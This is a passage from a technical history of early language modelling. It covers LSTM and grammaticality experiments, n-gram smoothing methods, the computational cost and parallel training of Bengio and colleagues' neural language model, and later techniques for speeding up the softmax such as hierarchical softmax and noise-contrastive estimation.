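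Another test used the embedded Reber grammar, an artificial grammar in which the second symbol of a string determines the second-to-last. This dependency is a little like agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a clause. The LSTM learned the grammar in every trial, after an average of 8,440 training sequences. Elman networks had not learned it after 200,000, according to results that Hochreiter took from a 1989 paper by Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland. The networks and settings differed, so the two figures can't be compared precisely, but the older design had difficulty with even a fairly short dependency.

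All the experiments in the 1997 paper used artificial data, some of it noisy, and the longest gaps exceeded 1,000 steps. Lecture notes also titled *Long Short-Term Memory* mention a later project to apply the method to speech rather than text, distinguishing spoken languages by their melody and rhythm.

Computing time is probably the main reason nobody trained a large LSTM on newspapers soon afterwards. The gates preserve the training signal, but the output layer still has to score every word in the vocabulary. A network with 100 cells, word vectors of 100 numbers and a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have needed about 6.4 million FLOP for each word of training text, 94% of them in the output layer. At 12 million FLOP/s, one pass through the 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus that Mahoney mentions would have taken almost eight months, or more than three weeks on a computer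 ten times as fast.

Unlike most later versions, the 1997 cell also had no gate for clearing its contents. It was therefore better suited to separate sequences, with a reset before each one, than to a continuous stream of text.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Some failures could be fixed without a new kind of network. In *Natural Language Grammatical Inference with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lawrence, Giles and Fong (2000) trained recurrent networks to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using native speakers' judgements of clear cases as the target answers. Noam Chomsky's theory attributes people's ability to make these judgements partly to innate knowledge of grammar, and Lawrence and colleagues wanted to know whether a network without that knowledge could learn to make them from examples.

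The networks were difficult to train at first, with problems that often do not arise for smaller grammars. Lawrence and colleagues kept backpropagation through time but added several techniques that helped gradient descent converge. They compared adjustments to the training procedure and also tried simulated annealing. With the improved procedure, two of the recurrent designs, Elman's network and Williams and Zipser's fully recurrent network, learned a suitable grammar. Lawrence and colleagues then extracted approximate rules from the trained networks in the form of finite-state automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols.

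They submitted the paper in November 1996, before the LSTM paper appeared in its journal. The result suggests that existing networks could do more than poor training procedures had allowed. But the task required only a yes-or-no answer for each sentence, not a probability for each of thousands of possible next words. Success at it is therefore weak evidence of how well the same network would have predicted the words in a newspaper.

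Much later, Sutskever (2013), in *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed part of the earlier difficulty to badly chosen random starting weights.

### How much text there was

The text collections of the 1990s were all small by the standards of current models. The Brown corpus, a sample of American writing published in 1961, has about one million words. The first release of the Penn Treebank had about 4.5 million, with grammatical labels added or corrected by hand. The labels were expensive to make, but a language model can learn from raw text, which newspapers and news agencies produced in much larger quantities. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) used about 284 million words from a corpus of North American business news.

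At 5.5 characters per word, that much text takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, or three CD-ROMs. This was about 24 times the memory in Mahoney's PC, but a program that counts words can read text from a disk in pieces. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992, distributed corpora of this kind, so research groups did not have to negotiate with each publisher or type in the text themselves. Other electronic text was harder to obtain and to prepare in a consistent form.

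Computing speed limited neural networks before the supply of text did. Schmidhuber and Heil's 600,000 characters amounted to about 110,000 words, and Goodman's corpus was 2,600 times as large. If a network with 100 hidden units had been trained on that corpus with Goodman's vocabulary of 58,546 words, its output layer would have needed about 35 million FLOP per word. At 12 million FLOP/s, one pass would have taken 26 years. An n-gram program would only have had to increase a few counts for each word.

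Larger corpora therefore helped n-gram models first. Although a neural network could generalise from a small sample, an n-gram model could use thousands of times as much text in the same time.

### How counting handles unseen phrases

Raw counts remained unusable even with more text, because they gave zero probability to any word sequence missing from the training data. Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, illustrate this with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". Counting pairs of words gives "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06 but gives "Cher read a book" zero, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training sentences.

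A zero is fatal in speech recognition, the main use of language models at the time. Given a recording, a recogniser looks for the sentence that maximises

P(sound | sentence) × P(sentence)

The second term comes from the language model. If it is zero, the recogniser can never choose the sentence, however clear the recording is.

Smoothing takes a little probability from the sequences in the corpus and gives it to the rest. Katz smoothing, from 1987, determines how much to take with the help of the Good–Turing formula. This formula replaces a count of r with

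(r + 1) × (number of sequences that occur r + 1 times) ÷ (number that occur r times)

If a million three-word sequences occur once and 200,000 occur twice, a count of 1 becomes 2 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.4. The reduction makes sense because many sequences that occur once appear by chance. Katz smoothing uses approximately this correction for counts of up to about 5 and leaves larger counts unchanged.

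Goodman uses phrases beginning with "party on" as an example, and we add numbers to show the whole calculation. Suppose "party on" occurs 20 times in a corpus, followed by "Monday" 11 times, "Wednesday" 8 times and "Stan" once, in "party on Stan Chen's birthday". "Tuesday" never follows it.

The two large counts stay the same, so "Monday" gets a probability of 11/20 and "Wednesday" gets 8/20. The single count for "Stan" falls from 1 to 0.4, and its probability from 0.05 to 0.02. This leaves 0.03 for all the words that never follow "party on".

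The model divides this amount by backing off, which means looking at the shorter context "on". Suppose the two-word model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.02 after "on", and gives "Monday", "Wednesday" and "Stan" a total of 0.04. The words that still need a share have a total of 0.96 in the two-word model, so we have to scale their probabilities by 0.03 ÷ 0.96, or 0.031:

P(Tuesday | party on) = 0.031 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0006

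The result is no longer zero but is much too low. Anyone who knew that Tuesday was a day of the week would put it much closer to the result for Monday. A neural network with similar vectors for the two words would tend to do the same.

Kneser–Ney smoothing, from 1995, improves the shorter-context estimate by counting how many different words come before each word. "Francisco" may be common in a corpus, but it nearly always follows "San". An ordinary back-off model relies on the word's high total count, so it gives "Francisco" too much probability after a word such as "on". If "Francisco" occurs 500 times in total, always after the same word, and "Tuesday" occurs 200 times in total, after 80 different words, their Kneser–Ney scores are 1 and 80. The method also subtracts a single fixed amount from each nonzero count, which makes it simpler than the Good–Turing correction.

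Chen and Goodman compared the main smoothing methods across different corpora and amounts of training text. Their own variation on Kneser–Ney smoothing consistently did best. Better smoothing lowered a speech recogniser's word error rate by up to one percentage point. This modest gain came only from changing how a program treated its counts.

### What an alternative had to beat

Prediction also took much less computation with an n-gram model. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in their 2003 paper that an n-gram model needs no softmax, because its probabilities already add up to one after training. At worst, the program looks for the three-word sequence, then the two-word sequence, then the single word, and multiplies a few stored numbers.

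A speech recogniser needs this speed because it compares many possible sentences for the same sound. The candidates often differ in the words that precede the one being predicted, and a neural network has to recalculate its output for each new context. Once trained, the small network in the first section needs about 2 million FLOP per context, so a machine running at 12 million FLOP/s could have processed six contexts per second. At that rate, it would have been difficult to keep up with a speaker while comparing more than two or three candidates.

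N-gram models needed memory more than any other resource, because a large corpus contains many different sequences to store. Goodman and Gao (2000), in *Language Model Size Reduction by Pruning and Clustering*, compared ways to shrink the tables. The simplest method deletes every sequence whose count is below a cutoff. When they removed only a small part of the model, the cutoff worked better than two more elaborate methods. Developers could save memory by giving up some accuracy, without changing the type of model.

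Most people used the simple version. Goodman described a trigram model with Katz smoothing as typical, then measured how much a combination of known improvements could add, including Kneser–Ney smoothing, longer word sequences, clustering and caching. Clustering groups similar words so that evidence about "Monday" and "Wednesday" also helps with "Tuesday". Caching raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the document, so it makes some use of distant context without a recurrent network.

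The full combination reduced perplexity by up to 50% compared with the Katz trigram when trained on 100,000 words, but by 41% when trained on 284 million, because more text partly reduced the advantage of the more complicated methods. Goodman also tried sequences of up to 20 words, but even in the largest models the benefit levelled off at five to seven words, since long sequences rarely repeat exactly.

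The effect on speech recognition was much smaller. On a version of the large corpus without punctuation, the combination reduced perplexity by 38% but the word error rate by only 8.9%. Goodman thought the combination's perplexity reductions were perhaps the largest anyone had reported against a fair baseline. These figures gave developers little reason to accept a much slower language model unless its predictions were dramatically better.

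The large reduction of 41% also shows that counting had not reached the limit of what was predictable in text. Clustering provided some of the benefit expected from word vectors. In 2001, no one had yet demonstrated neural networks on the same scale.

### What faster machines could have changed

Faster computers alone could have removed most of the obstacles for a network with a fixed window of a few words. Such a network has only a few layers and does not pass its training signal through a long series of time steps. On a computer a thousand times as fast, the 26-year pass through Goodman's corpus would have taken about ten days. Counting word sequences would have become faster too, but it was already fast enough for the text researchers had.

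For an ordinary recurrent network, the same increase in speed helps much less. Suppose, optimistically, that halving the training signal only doubles the time needed to learn from it. If the signal halves at every step, a thousandfold increase in speed extends the network's reach by ten steps. If each step preserves 90% of the signal, the gain is about 66 steps. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because the stronger corrections from recent words interfere with the weak ones from distant words. With a different design that could run on the computers of 1997, the LSTM reached 100 steps after 5,040 training sequences, while ordinary backpropagation had failed after 5 million.

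Slow computers also delayed the discovery of training methods that would have worked on them. Finding a good training procedure takes many attempts, and Lawrence and colleagues had to compare several before their networks learned. A researcher whose experiments take three days can run about ten in a month, compared with more than 8,000 if each takes five minutes.

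## 2000 to 2003: the first large neural language model

In 2000, two research groups independently published neural networks that predicted the next word of a text. One group's networks were so simple that they could learn little more than a table of word pairs. The other group, at the University of Montreal, used word vectors and a hidden layer, and by 2003 it had trained a network with 12 million weights on 14 million words of news.

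### A network with one input word

Xu and Rudnicky (2000), in *Can Artificial Neural Networks Learn Language Models?*, reported that a neural network had learned a language model that performed better than standard statistical methods. Their networks had no hidden layer and took only one previous word as input. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that such networks could capture essentially only the statistics of single words and word pairs.

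In a network of this kind, the previous word switches on one input unit, and a separate weight connects that unit to each possible next word:

score(next word) = bias(next word) + weight(previous word, next word)

A vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 100 million of these weights, one for each pair of words, so the network is a bigram table in another form. The weights that best fit the training text reproduce the raw bigram frequencies. The network can therefore predict new text better than raw counts only if training stops before it reaches the best fit, which works as a kind of smoothing. Like Mahoney's network, it cannot apply what it learns about "cat" to "dog".

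Xu and Rudnicky showed that gradient descent could produce competitive word probabilities, but their network generalised poorly, and better generalisation was the main reason for using a network. *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models* (2019) attributes the poor generalisation to the lack of a hidden layer. This is probably only part of the explanation, because one of the networks that Bengio and colleagues tested also had no hidden layer, but it had word vectors and four words of context, and it predicted text about as well as their best n-gram model.

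### The Montreal model, layer by layer

Bengio and colleagues presented their model at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2000 and published a longer paper in 2003. A single equation gives the scores of all the words in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Their largest experiment used news text from the Associated Press (AP). The network had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, a window of five previous words, word vectors of 100 numbers, and 60 hidden units.

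The vectors of the five previous words together form x, a list of 500 numbers. All five positions use the same table of vectors, so a word has the same vector wherever it appears in the window. The network uses the weights in H to combine the 500 numbers into 60 sums, then adds the biases d and applies tanh.

The weights U turn the 60 hidden values into a score for each of the 17,964 words. A second set of weights, W, connects the word vectors directly to the same scores, though some of the networks did not have these connections. Each word also has its own bias in b, which can make common words more likely in every context. A softmax turns the scores y into probabilities.

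The shared vectors allow the network to learn about many sentences from one. Six of the seven words in "The cat is walking in the bedroom" have a close substitute in "A dog was running in a room", and swapping them in every combination makes 64 (2⁶) sentences. Once the network has similar vectors for the matching words, training on one of these sentences raises the probability of the other 63 to some extent.

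Even a large corpus lacks many of the word sequences that appear in new text. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reported that a third of the three-word sequences in new newspaper articles did not appear in a corpus of 38 million words from the same source.

The network had to learn the vectors and the prediction together to perform well. In their 2000 paper, Bengio and colleagues also built vectors in advance from counts of the contexts in which each word occurred, so that words with similar contexts had similar vectors. With these vectors fixed during training, the network had a perplexity of 346 on the Brown corpus, compared with 348 for a smoothed trigram model. When training could adjust the vectors, perplexity fell to 265. Starting from random vectors worked almost as well, so the benefit came from training the vectors.

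The design shared information only between words in the context. Each word that the network could predict had its own 560 output weights, 500 in W and 60 in U, separate from its word vector. The network could learn similar output weights for "Monday" and "Tuesday", but only from examples of each. Bengio and colleagues also tried using the word vectors for both the context words and the predicted word, but perplexity was about 2% worse in the 2000 experiments.

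### Three weeks on 40 processors

The sizes of the layers are enough to calculate the cost of the AP News run.

| Part of the network | Weights | Share of the multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Word-vector table (17,964 × 100) | 1,796,400 | 0% |
| Hidden layer, H (500 × 60) | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Hidden layer to output, U (60 × 17,964) | 1,077,840 | 10.7% |
| Direct connections to output, W (500 × 17,964) | 8,982,000 | 89.0% |

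For each word of training text, the network multiplied about 10.1 million weights, not counting the word-vector table, and 99.7% of them were in the output layer. At six operations per weight, that is about 61 million FLOP per word, so five epochs over 14 million words took about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Because training updated the weights after every word, the total could be as high as 5.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, using Epoch AI's count of eight operations per weight. Even the lower figure is more than 300 times the table's highest estimate for Schmidhuber and Heil's text compressor.

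This run took Bengio and colleagues about three weeks on 40 processors. Each processor therefore averaged about 58 million floating-point operations per second. The processors were 1.2 GHz AMD Athlons, so each completed only about one operation every 20 clock cycles.

Bengio and colleagues named memory access as one limit on speed. The weights of their largest network took up almost 100 megabytes, which is consistent with 12 million weights at eight bytes each. Forty processors shared the output layer, so each held about 2 megabytes of it. For every word, a processor had to read its whole share to calculate the scores, read it again to calculate the corrections, and write the new values back. At 39 words per second, that comes to about 230 megabytes of memory traffic per second for each processor, with only a few operations for each number fetched. Modern training applies the same weights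 to thousands of tokens before changing them, so it does far more arithmetic with each number it fetches.

At 400 trillion FLOP/s, roughly the speed per chip that Meta sustained when training Llama 3, the AP News run would take about ten seconds. A network this small could not reach that speed if training still updated its weights after every word. On a chip that could move 3 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, reading the output weights twice and writing them once for each word would take about an hour and a half over the whole run. The ten-second figure also assumes shorter, less precise numbers than the eight-byte ones, and Bengio and colleagues had found high precision very important for good results on their larger corpora.

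### Dividing the network between processors

The AP News run would have taken more than two years on a single Athlon. Bengio and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the work.

Bengio and colleagues first used computers whose processors all shared one memory. Each processor trained on a different part of the text and updated the same set of weights. The first version of the program locked the weights during each update so that two processors could not write to them at once. This made training extremely slow because the processors spent most of their time waiting for one another. The team then removed the locks. One processor sometimes overwrote part of another's update, but this did not seem to slow down learning.

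This method worked, but large shared-memory computers were very expensive, and their processors tended to be slower than those in ordinary PCs. A cluster of ordinary processors was faster for the money, but each processor had its own memory, so they had to send the weights to one another over a network. Sending 95 megabytes over a gigabit connection takes about three quarters of a second, so doing this once for every word of the AP News run would have taken more than a year and a half.

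On the cluster, Bengio and colleagues therefore divided the network instead of the text. All 40 processors worked on the same word at the same time, and each was responsible for about 450 of the 17,964 possible next words. One training step went as follows:

1. Every processor looked up the five word vectors and calculated the hidden layer. They all repeated the same work, but it was only 0.3% of the total.
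2. Each processor calculated the scores of its own 450 words, took their exponentials and added them up.
3. The processors shared these 40 sums to get the total for the softmax, and each divided its own exponentials by it.
4. Each processor corrected the output weights of its own words and calculated what those words contributed to the error signal for the layers below.
5. The processors added these contributions together, and each made the same corrections to its copy of the hidden layer and the word vectors.

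The output weights stayed on the processors that used them. For each word, a processor had to share only its part of the softmax sum, an error signal of 560 numbers, and its highest score, which was needed to keep the exponentials within a range the computer could handle. At eight bytes each, these numbers take up about 4.5 kilobytes, roughly 20,000 times less than the full set of weights.

Communication between processors took only a fifteenth of the running time. The method suited this network because nearly all of the computation was in the output layer, where each word's score does not depend on the others. It also needed a fast connection, since the processors had to exchange numbers several times for every word. For slower connections, Bengio and colleagues suggested exchanging results for several words at once, although training might then need more passes through the text.

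### Results on two corpora

The smaller experiment used the Brown corpus, with 800,000 words for training, 200,000 for choosing the settings and about 181,000 for the final test. The AP News experiment used about a million words for choosing the settings and another million for the final test. Bengio and colleagues compared their networks with several n-gram models, including some that used Chen and Goodman's version of Kneser–Ney smoothing and class-based models, which cluster words.

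| Model | Test perplexity, Brown | Test perplexity, AP News |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed trigram | 336 | 132 |
| Kneser–Ney, three-word sequences | 323 | 127 |
| Kneser–Ney, five-word sequences | 321 | 117 |
| Best class-based n-gram | 312 | Not listed |
| Neural network alone | 276 | Not listed |
| Neural network mixed with the smoothed trigram | 252 | 109 |

The mixed model on Brown averaged the probabilities from the network and the trigram. Averaging helped in every case tested, which suggests that the two models gave low probabilities to the right word in different places.

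Bengio and colleagues reported improvements of about 24% on Brown and 8% on AP News, meaning that the best n-gram model's perplexity was that much higher than the network's. Measured the usual way, as a reduction from the n-gram model's perplexity, the gains were 19% and 7%.

The network also made better use of context. On the Brown corpus, increasing the context from two words to four reduced one network's perplexity from 293 to 279. The same change reduced the Kneser–Ney model's perplexity only from 323 to 321, because most four-word contexts in the test text had never occurred in such a small training corpus.

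### Whether the gain was worth the price

Rosenfeld's rule of thumb was that a 5% reduction in perplexity usually makes no practical difference, while a 10% to 20% reduction is noteworthy and usually improves an application somewhat. By this standard, the Brown result was worth having, but the AP News result was barely above what developers could ignore. The AP News result was more relevant because developers usually had much more text than the Brown corpus.

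The gain on AP News was smaller partly because the baseline was stronger. Compared with the smoothed trigram, the mixed network reduced perplexity by 25% on Brown and 17% on AP News. But with 14 million words of AP News to count, longer sequences became useful, and the five-word Kneser–Ney model reduced perplexity by 11% from the trigram with very little computation. The network's further 7% reduction took 840 processor-days. In their 2000 paper, Bengio and colleagues had reported a 17% reduction on 32 million words of Canadian parliamentary proceedings in French, but only against a smoothed trigram. The gain would probably have been smaller against a five-word Kneser–Ney model.

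Mixing also makes the AP News result harder to judge, because the 2003 paper lists no perplexity for the network alone on that corpus, and the n-gram models had no second model to correct their mistakes. On Brown, where the paper reports the network both alone and mixed, the network alone was 12% better than the best n-gram model.

Other methods seemed to offer more. Goodman's combination of n-gram improvements reduced perplexity by 41%. Rosenfeld reported that a maximum-entropy model, which combines many kinds of evidence about the next word in one formula, reduced perplexity by up to 39% and speech recognition errors by up to 14%. These models also took a lot of computation to train, and the figures come from different corpora. Choosing suitable training text could matter even more. Rosenfeld noted that a model trained on Dow Jones news had twice the perplexity on Associated Press news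 from the same period as on Dow Jones news.

An earlier language model based on a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the previous 20 words, had also produced discouraging results. It took many months to train and reduced perplexity by only 4% compared with a trigram model. Mixing the two models gave a further 9% reduction. A second attempt was disappointing too, and researchers largely abandoned the approach.

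The model would probably have helped a speech recogniser only slightly. If word errors fell with perplexity at the same rate as in Goodman's experiments, a 7% reduction in perplexity would remove less than 2% of the errors. Bengio and colleagues did not test their model in a recogniser, but they cited 2002 work by Schwenk and Gauvain in which a neural model reduced word error rate.

Training on larger corpora was impractical. At the same speed, the 40 processors would have needed about 14 months to train for five epochs on Goodman's 284 million words, or almost four years with his larger vocabulary.

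The method might have done better on AP News with more training or better settings. After five epochs, the network showed no sign of overfitting, which is when a network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text. Each epoch took about four days, which left little opportunity to look for better settings. The paper lists only one network for AP News, compared with ten for Brown.

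The one AP News network may also have used more computation than it needed. Its direct connections accounted for 89% of the multiplications, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether these connections were useful. On the Brown corpus, the best mixed model used a network without them, although training took 20 epochs instead of 10. Removing them from the AP News network would have cut the work per word by a factor of nine. Even with twice as many epochs, the run would have taken about five days, though the perplexity might have been different.

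N-gram models were running out of room to improve. Rosenfeld cited an informal estimate from IBM that trigram models would stop benefiting from more text at a few billion words, and he thought the quality of existing models was already levelling off. This gave researchers looking for a new direction good reason to continue with neural networks, although it made sense for developers who needed a better recogniser that year to wait. *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov and colleagues, 2010) still described neural models as superior to n-grams except for the large amount of computation needed to train them.

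Bengio and colleagues made faster training a priority. In their 2003 paper, they proposed arranging the vocabulary as a tree to avoid scoring every word, and cited a new sampling method that had already made training a related network 100 times faster.

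## 2002 to 2013: cheaper ways to compute word probabilities

In the Montreal network of 2003, the output layer accounted for 99.7% of the multiplications, because the softmax has to include every word in the vocabulary. Over the next ten years, researchers found several ways to avoid most of this work. In two comparisons on the same text, the new methods made training 14 times and 1,600 times faster.

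### Why the softmax involves every word

Training raises the logarithm of the true word's probability. With a softmax, this logarithm is the true word's score minus the logarithm of a sum over the whole vocabulary, so each correction to the weights also has two parts:

correction = (gradient of the true word's score) − (sum over all words of P(word) × gradient of that word's score)

The second part lowers every word's score in proportion to its probability. If the second word is the true one in the earlier three-word example, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the corrections to the scores are −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09.

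With 18,000 words there are 18,000 corrections, and most are tiny. A word with a probability of one in a million receives a correction of one millionth, but calculating it takes as much arithmetic as for the most likely word. The program cannot skip the unlikely words because it has to score every word to identify them.

### Short lists

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to have the network predict fewer words. Schwenk and Gauvain, who had been using neural models in speech recognition since 2002, had the network predict only the most frequent words and used an n-gram model for the rest, as Mnih and Teh describe in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models* (2012).

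The combined probabilities still have to add up to one. One way to ensure this is to let the n-gram model decide how much probability the listed words receive in total, and let the network divide that amount among them:

P(listed word) = P(listed word, from the network) × P(any listed word, from the n-gram model)

P(other word) = P(other word, from the n-gram model)

If the n-gram model gives the listed words a total probability of 0.9 and the network gives "sat" 0.2, the final probability of "sat" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A list of 2,000 words from a vocabulary of 18,000 makes the output layer nine times smaller, and the network still makes most of the predictions because common words make up most of any text. But rare words keep their n-gram probabilities, and a network would have helped these words most because their counts are the least reliable.

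*Recurrent neural network based language model* used a cruder method that needed no n-gram model. Mikolov and colleagues merged all words below a certain frequency into one "rare" output and, in every context, divided its probability equally among them. If 5,000 words share a probability of 0.05, each gets 0.00001.

### Importance sampling

Bengio and Senécal (2003), in *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling*, kept the full vocabulary but estimated the second part of the correction from a few sampled words. One training step works as follows:

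1. The program scores the true word.
2. It draws a number of other words from a simple distribution Q, such as the words' overall frequencies in the corpus, and scores them too.
3. It gives each sampled word a weight of exp(score) ÷ Q(word).
4. It divides each weight by the total and uses the results in place of the softmax probabilities.

Dividing by Q corrects for the program drawing some words more often than others. If it draws one word twice as often as another, that word counts half as much each time.

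The method works badly when the network's predictions differ greatly from Q. Suppose "Francisco" makes up one in 100,000 words of a corpus, but the network gives it a probability of 0.5 after "San". With 100 samples per step, the program draws "Francisco" about once in 1,000 steps. In the other 999, nothing in the sample lowers the word's score, so the score rises whenever "San Francisco" appears in the text. When the program does draw the word, its weight is about a thousand times that of the other 99 samples together, and the network receives a very large correction.

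This problem gets worse as training continues, because the network moves further from Q. According to Mnih and Teh, longer n-grams worked much worse as Q than single-word frequencies in Bengio and Senécal's experiments, even though a more accurate n-gram model might seem a better choice. Bengio and Senécal first controlled the errors by drawing more samples as training went on, which slowed training. They later used an n-gram model that changed along with the network. This gave a larger speed-up but took more memory and was considerably harder to program.

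Senécal and Bengio described the second method in a September 2003 research report, *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Senécal wrote in *Internship Report* (2003) that the NIPS conference had rejected an article on the work. The journal version appeared only in 2008.

When Mnih and Teh tried the 2003 version of importance sampling, training broke down in nearly every experiment, even with hundreds of effective samples. The only successful run was for a model that predicted single-word frequencies, with those same frequencies as Q. Sampling also sped up only training, so a recogniser that needed exact probabilities still had to calculate the full sum.

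### Fourteen decisions instead of 18,000 scores

A tree-structured output layer, or hierarchical softmax, replaces one choice among all the words with a series of choices between two branches. Each word is a leaf of the tree, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it. In an example from the course slides *Natural language processing*, the path to "cat" goes left, right and right. If these branches have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, "cat" has a probability of 0.24.

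Each fork, or node, has its own vector and bias. The network calculates a context vector from the previous words, multiplies it number by number with the node's vector, and adds up the products:

P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(sum of products + bias)))

P(right) is 1 minus P(left). Because the probabilities of the two branches add up to one at every node, the probabilities of all the words do too, and the program never has to sum over the vocabulary.

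In a balanced tree of 18,000 words, 14,768 words take 14 two-way decisions to reach and the other 3,232 take 15, because 14 decisions can distinguish only 2¹⁴, or 16,384, words. With vectors of 100 numbers, 14 decisions take 1,400 multiplications, while scoring all 18,000 words takes 1.8 million. Each training step changes only the tree nodes on the path to the correct word.

The tree also makes it faster to find the probability of a particular word after training, which is what a speech recogniser needs. It does not save memory, because 18,000 words need 17,999 nodes, each with its own vector. Calculating the probabilities of all possible next words still means visiting every node.

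Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, built their tree, with some manual editing, from WordNet, a database of relationships such as "a dog is an animal". The course slides report a 258-fold speed-up "with a slight decrease in performance". Mnih and Hinton, however, wrote in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model* that the tree model had beaten class-based trigrams but performed considerably worse than the ordinary neural model.

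In 2008, Mnih and Hinton replaced WordNet with a tree that a program built from the text itself:

1. Train a model on a tree with the words in random order.
2. For each word, average the context vectors that this model produces just before the word occurs. Words that follow similar contexts have similar averages.
3. Divide the words into two clusters according to these averages, then keep dividing each cluster in the same way.
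4. Train a new model on the resulting tree.

Building a tree for nearly 18,000 words took only a few minutes. Mnih and Hinton also simplified the network. Morin and Bengio's model recalculated its hidden layer at each node, but theirs calculated a single context vector, a weighted sum of the previous words' vectors, and used it at every node.

They tested the models on the Montreal group's AP News corpus, with the same vocabulary.

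| Model | Decisions or scores per word | Test perplexity | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 14.2 | 151.2 | 4 |
| Balanced tree built from the text | 14.3 | 131.3 | 4 |
| Unbalanced tree built from the text | 16.1 | 127.0 | 4 |
| Four trees joined together, with repeated words | 143.2 | 112.1 | 32 |
| Ordinary softmax | 17,964 | 117.0 | 6,420 |
| Kneser–Ney, five-word sequences | – | 123.2 | – |

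The balanced tree was 1,600 times faster than the softmax, but its perplexity was 12% higher and also worse than the n-gram model's. The softmax version multiplied about 1.85 million weights for each word and the tree version about 1,930, which explains a factor of about 960. Much of the remaining difference probably came from memory, since the tree version fetched only a few vectors at each step instead of the whole output table.

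Joining four trees recovered the lost accuracy. A word could appear at several leaves, and its probability was the sum of the probabilities of those leaves. This model was 200 times faster than the softmax and had a 4% lower perplexity, though it had almost seven times as many node vectors. The words with the most leaves were fairly rare ones that were hard to place in any cluster, although Mnih and Hinton had expected repeated leaves to help with words that have several meanings.

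### Word classes

A tree can also have just two levels. The network first predicts a class of words and then a word within that class:

P(word | context) = P(class | context) × P(word | class, context)

If 18,000 words are divided into 134 classes of about 134 words each, the network computes 268 scores instead of 18,000, a 67-fold reduction. With 200,000 words in 447 classes of about 447, the reduction is 224-fold, so the method saves more computation when the vocabulary is larger.

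Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, reported speed-ups of more than 100 times on large data sets, usually with perplexity 5% to 10% higher. He grouped words into classes by how common they were. This was much easier than building a tree, but it put words with unrelated meanings in the same class, which may explain part of the increase in perplexity.

A loss of 5% to 10% could have cancelled out the Montreal network's 7% gain on AP News. That loss was easier to accept once faster training let researchers use larger networks and more text.

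### Telling real words from random ones

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010 for other kinds of statistical model, turns word prediction into a yes-or-no question. For each true word in the text, the program draws k "noise" words according to their overall frequencies. The network then has to estimate whether each word came from the text or from the random draw:

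P(from the text) = p ÷ (p + k × q)

Here p is the network's probability for the word in this context, and q is the word's overall frequency. Suppose k is 25, and after "the cat" the network gives "sat" a probability of 0.02, while "sat" makes up 0.0001 of the corpus. The formula gives 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 25 × 0.0001), or 0.89. Since "sat" came from the text, training raises its score, with a correction of 1 − 0.89, or 0.11. If one of the noise words is "of", with p = 0.01 and q = 0.03, the formula gives 0.013, and training lowers its score, with a correction of 0.013.

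These corrections never exceed 1 in size, so a rare word like "Francisco" cannot cause the large jumps that it can under importance sampling. As k increases, the average correction approaches the full softmax correction.

The formula still contains p, which would normally require the sum over all words. Mnih and Teh at first treated this sum as one more number to learn for each context. They then found that they could set it to 1 everywhere, so that p was just exp(score), without making the trained models any worse. Training itself pushed the values of exp(score) towards adding up to about one. (They still calculated the full sum when measuring perplexity.)

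They compared the method with ordinary softmax training on 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and a context of two words.

| Training method | Test perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 163.5 | 21 hours |
| 1 noise word | 192.5 | 1.5 hours |
| 5 noise words | 172.6 | 1.5 hours |
| 25 noise words | 163.1 | 1.5 hours |
| 100 noise words | 159.1 | 1.5 hours |

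With 25 noise words, training was 14 times faster and the model was just as accurate. But when every word in the vocabulary was equally likely to be drawn as noise, perplexity with 25 noise words rose to 195.1.

Mnih and Teh had calculated that each update should be 45 times faster. The new method needed about twice as many epochs, which reduces the expected speedup to a factor of about 22. The rest of the shortfall, a factor of about 1.6, seems to come mainly from the softmax program's better use of fast matrix routines.

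The number of noise words hardly affected training time because the output layer no longer accounted for most of the computation. Calculating the context vector took 20,000 multiplications, while scoring 25 noise words took 2,500. For a larger experiment, Mnih and Teh therefore simplified the context vector calculation as well, as Mnih and Hinton had done. They trained models on 47 million words from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free electronic books, with a vocabulary of almost 80,000 words. Each model took one to two days on a single processor core. The AP News run had taken three weeks on 40 processors, with less than a third of the text and less than a quarter of the vocabulary.

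They tested these models on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five possible answers. The best model chose correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier method and about 39% for n-gram models. Humans can score above 90%. A smaller model with a five-word context scored 49.3%, against 38.7% for a five-word n-gram model, even though its perplexity was worse, at 129.8 against 121.5. Perplexity therefore did not reflect some of the benefit of a neural model on this task.

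In 2013, the word-vector program word2vec used a simpler version, negative sampling. It replaces k × q in the formula with 1:

P(from the text) = exp(score) ÷ (exp(score) + 1)

The score no longer gives a probability directly. With perfect training it would equal ln(p ÷ (k × q)), which measures how much more common a word is in this context than in the random draw. This score is enough for learning word vectors, but a speech recogniser that needs probabilities would have to convert it.

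### Ranking phrases instead of predicting words

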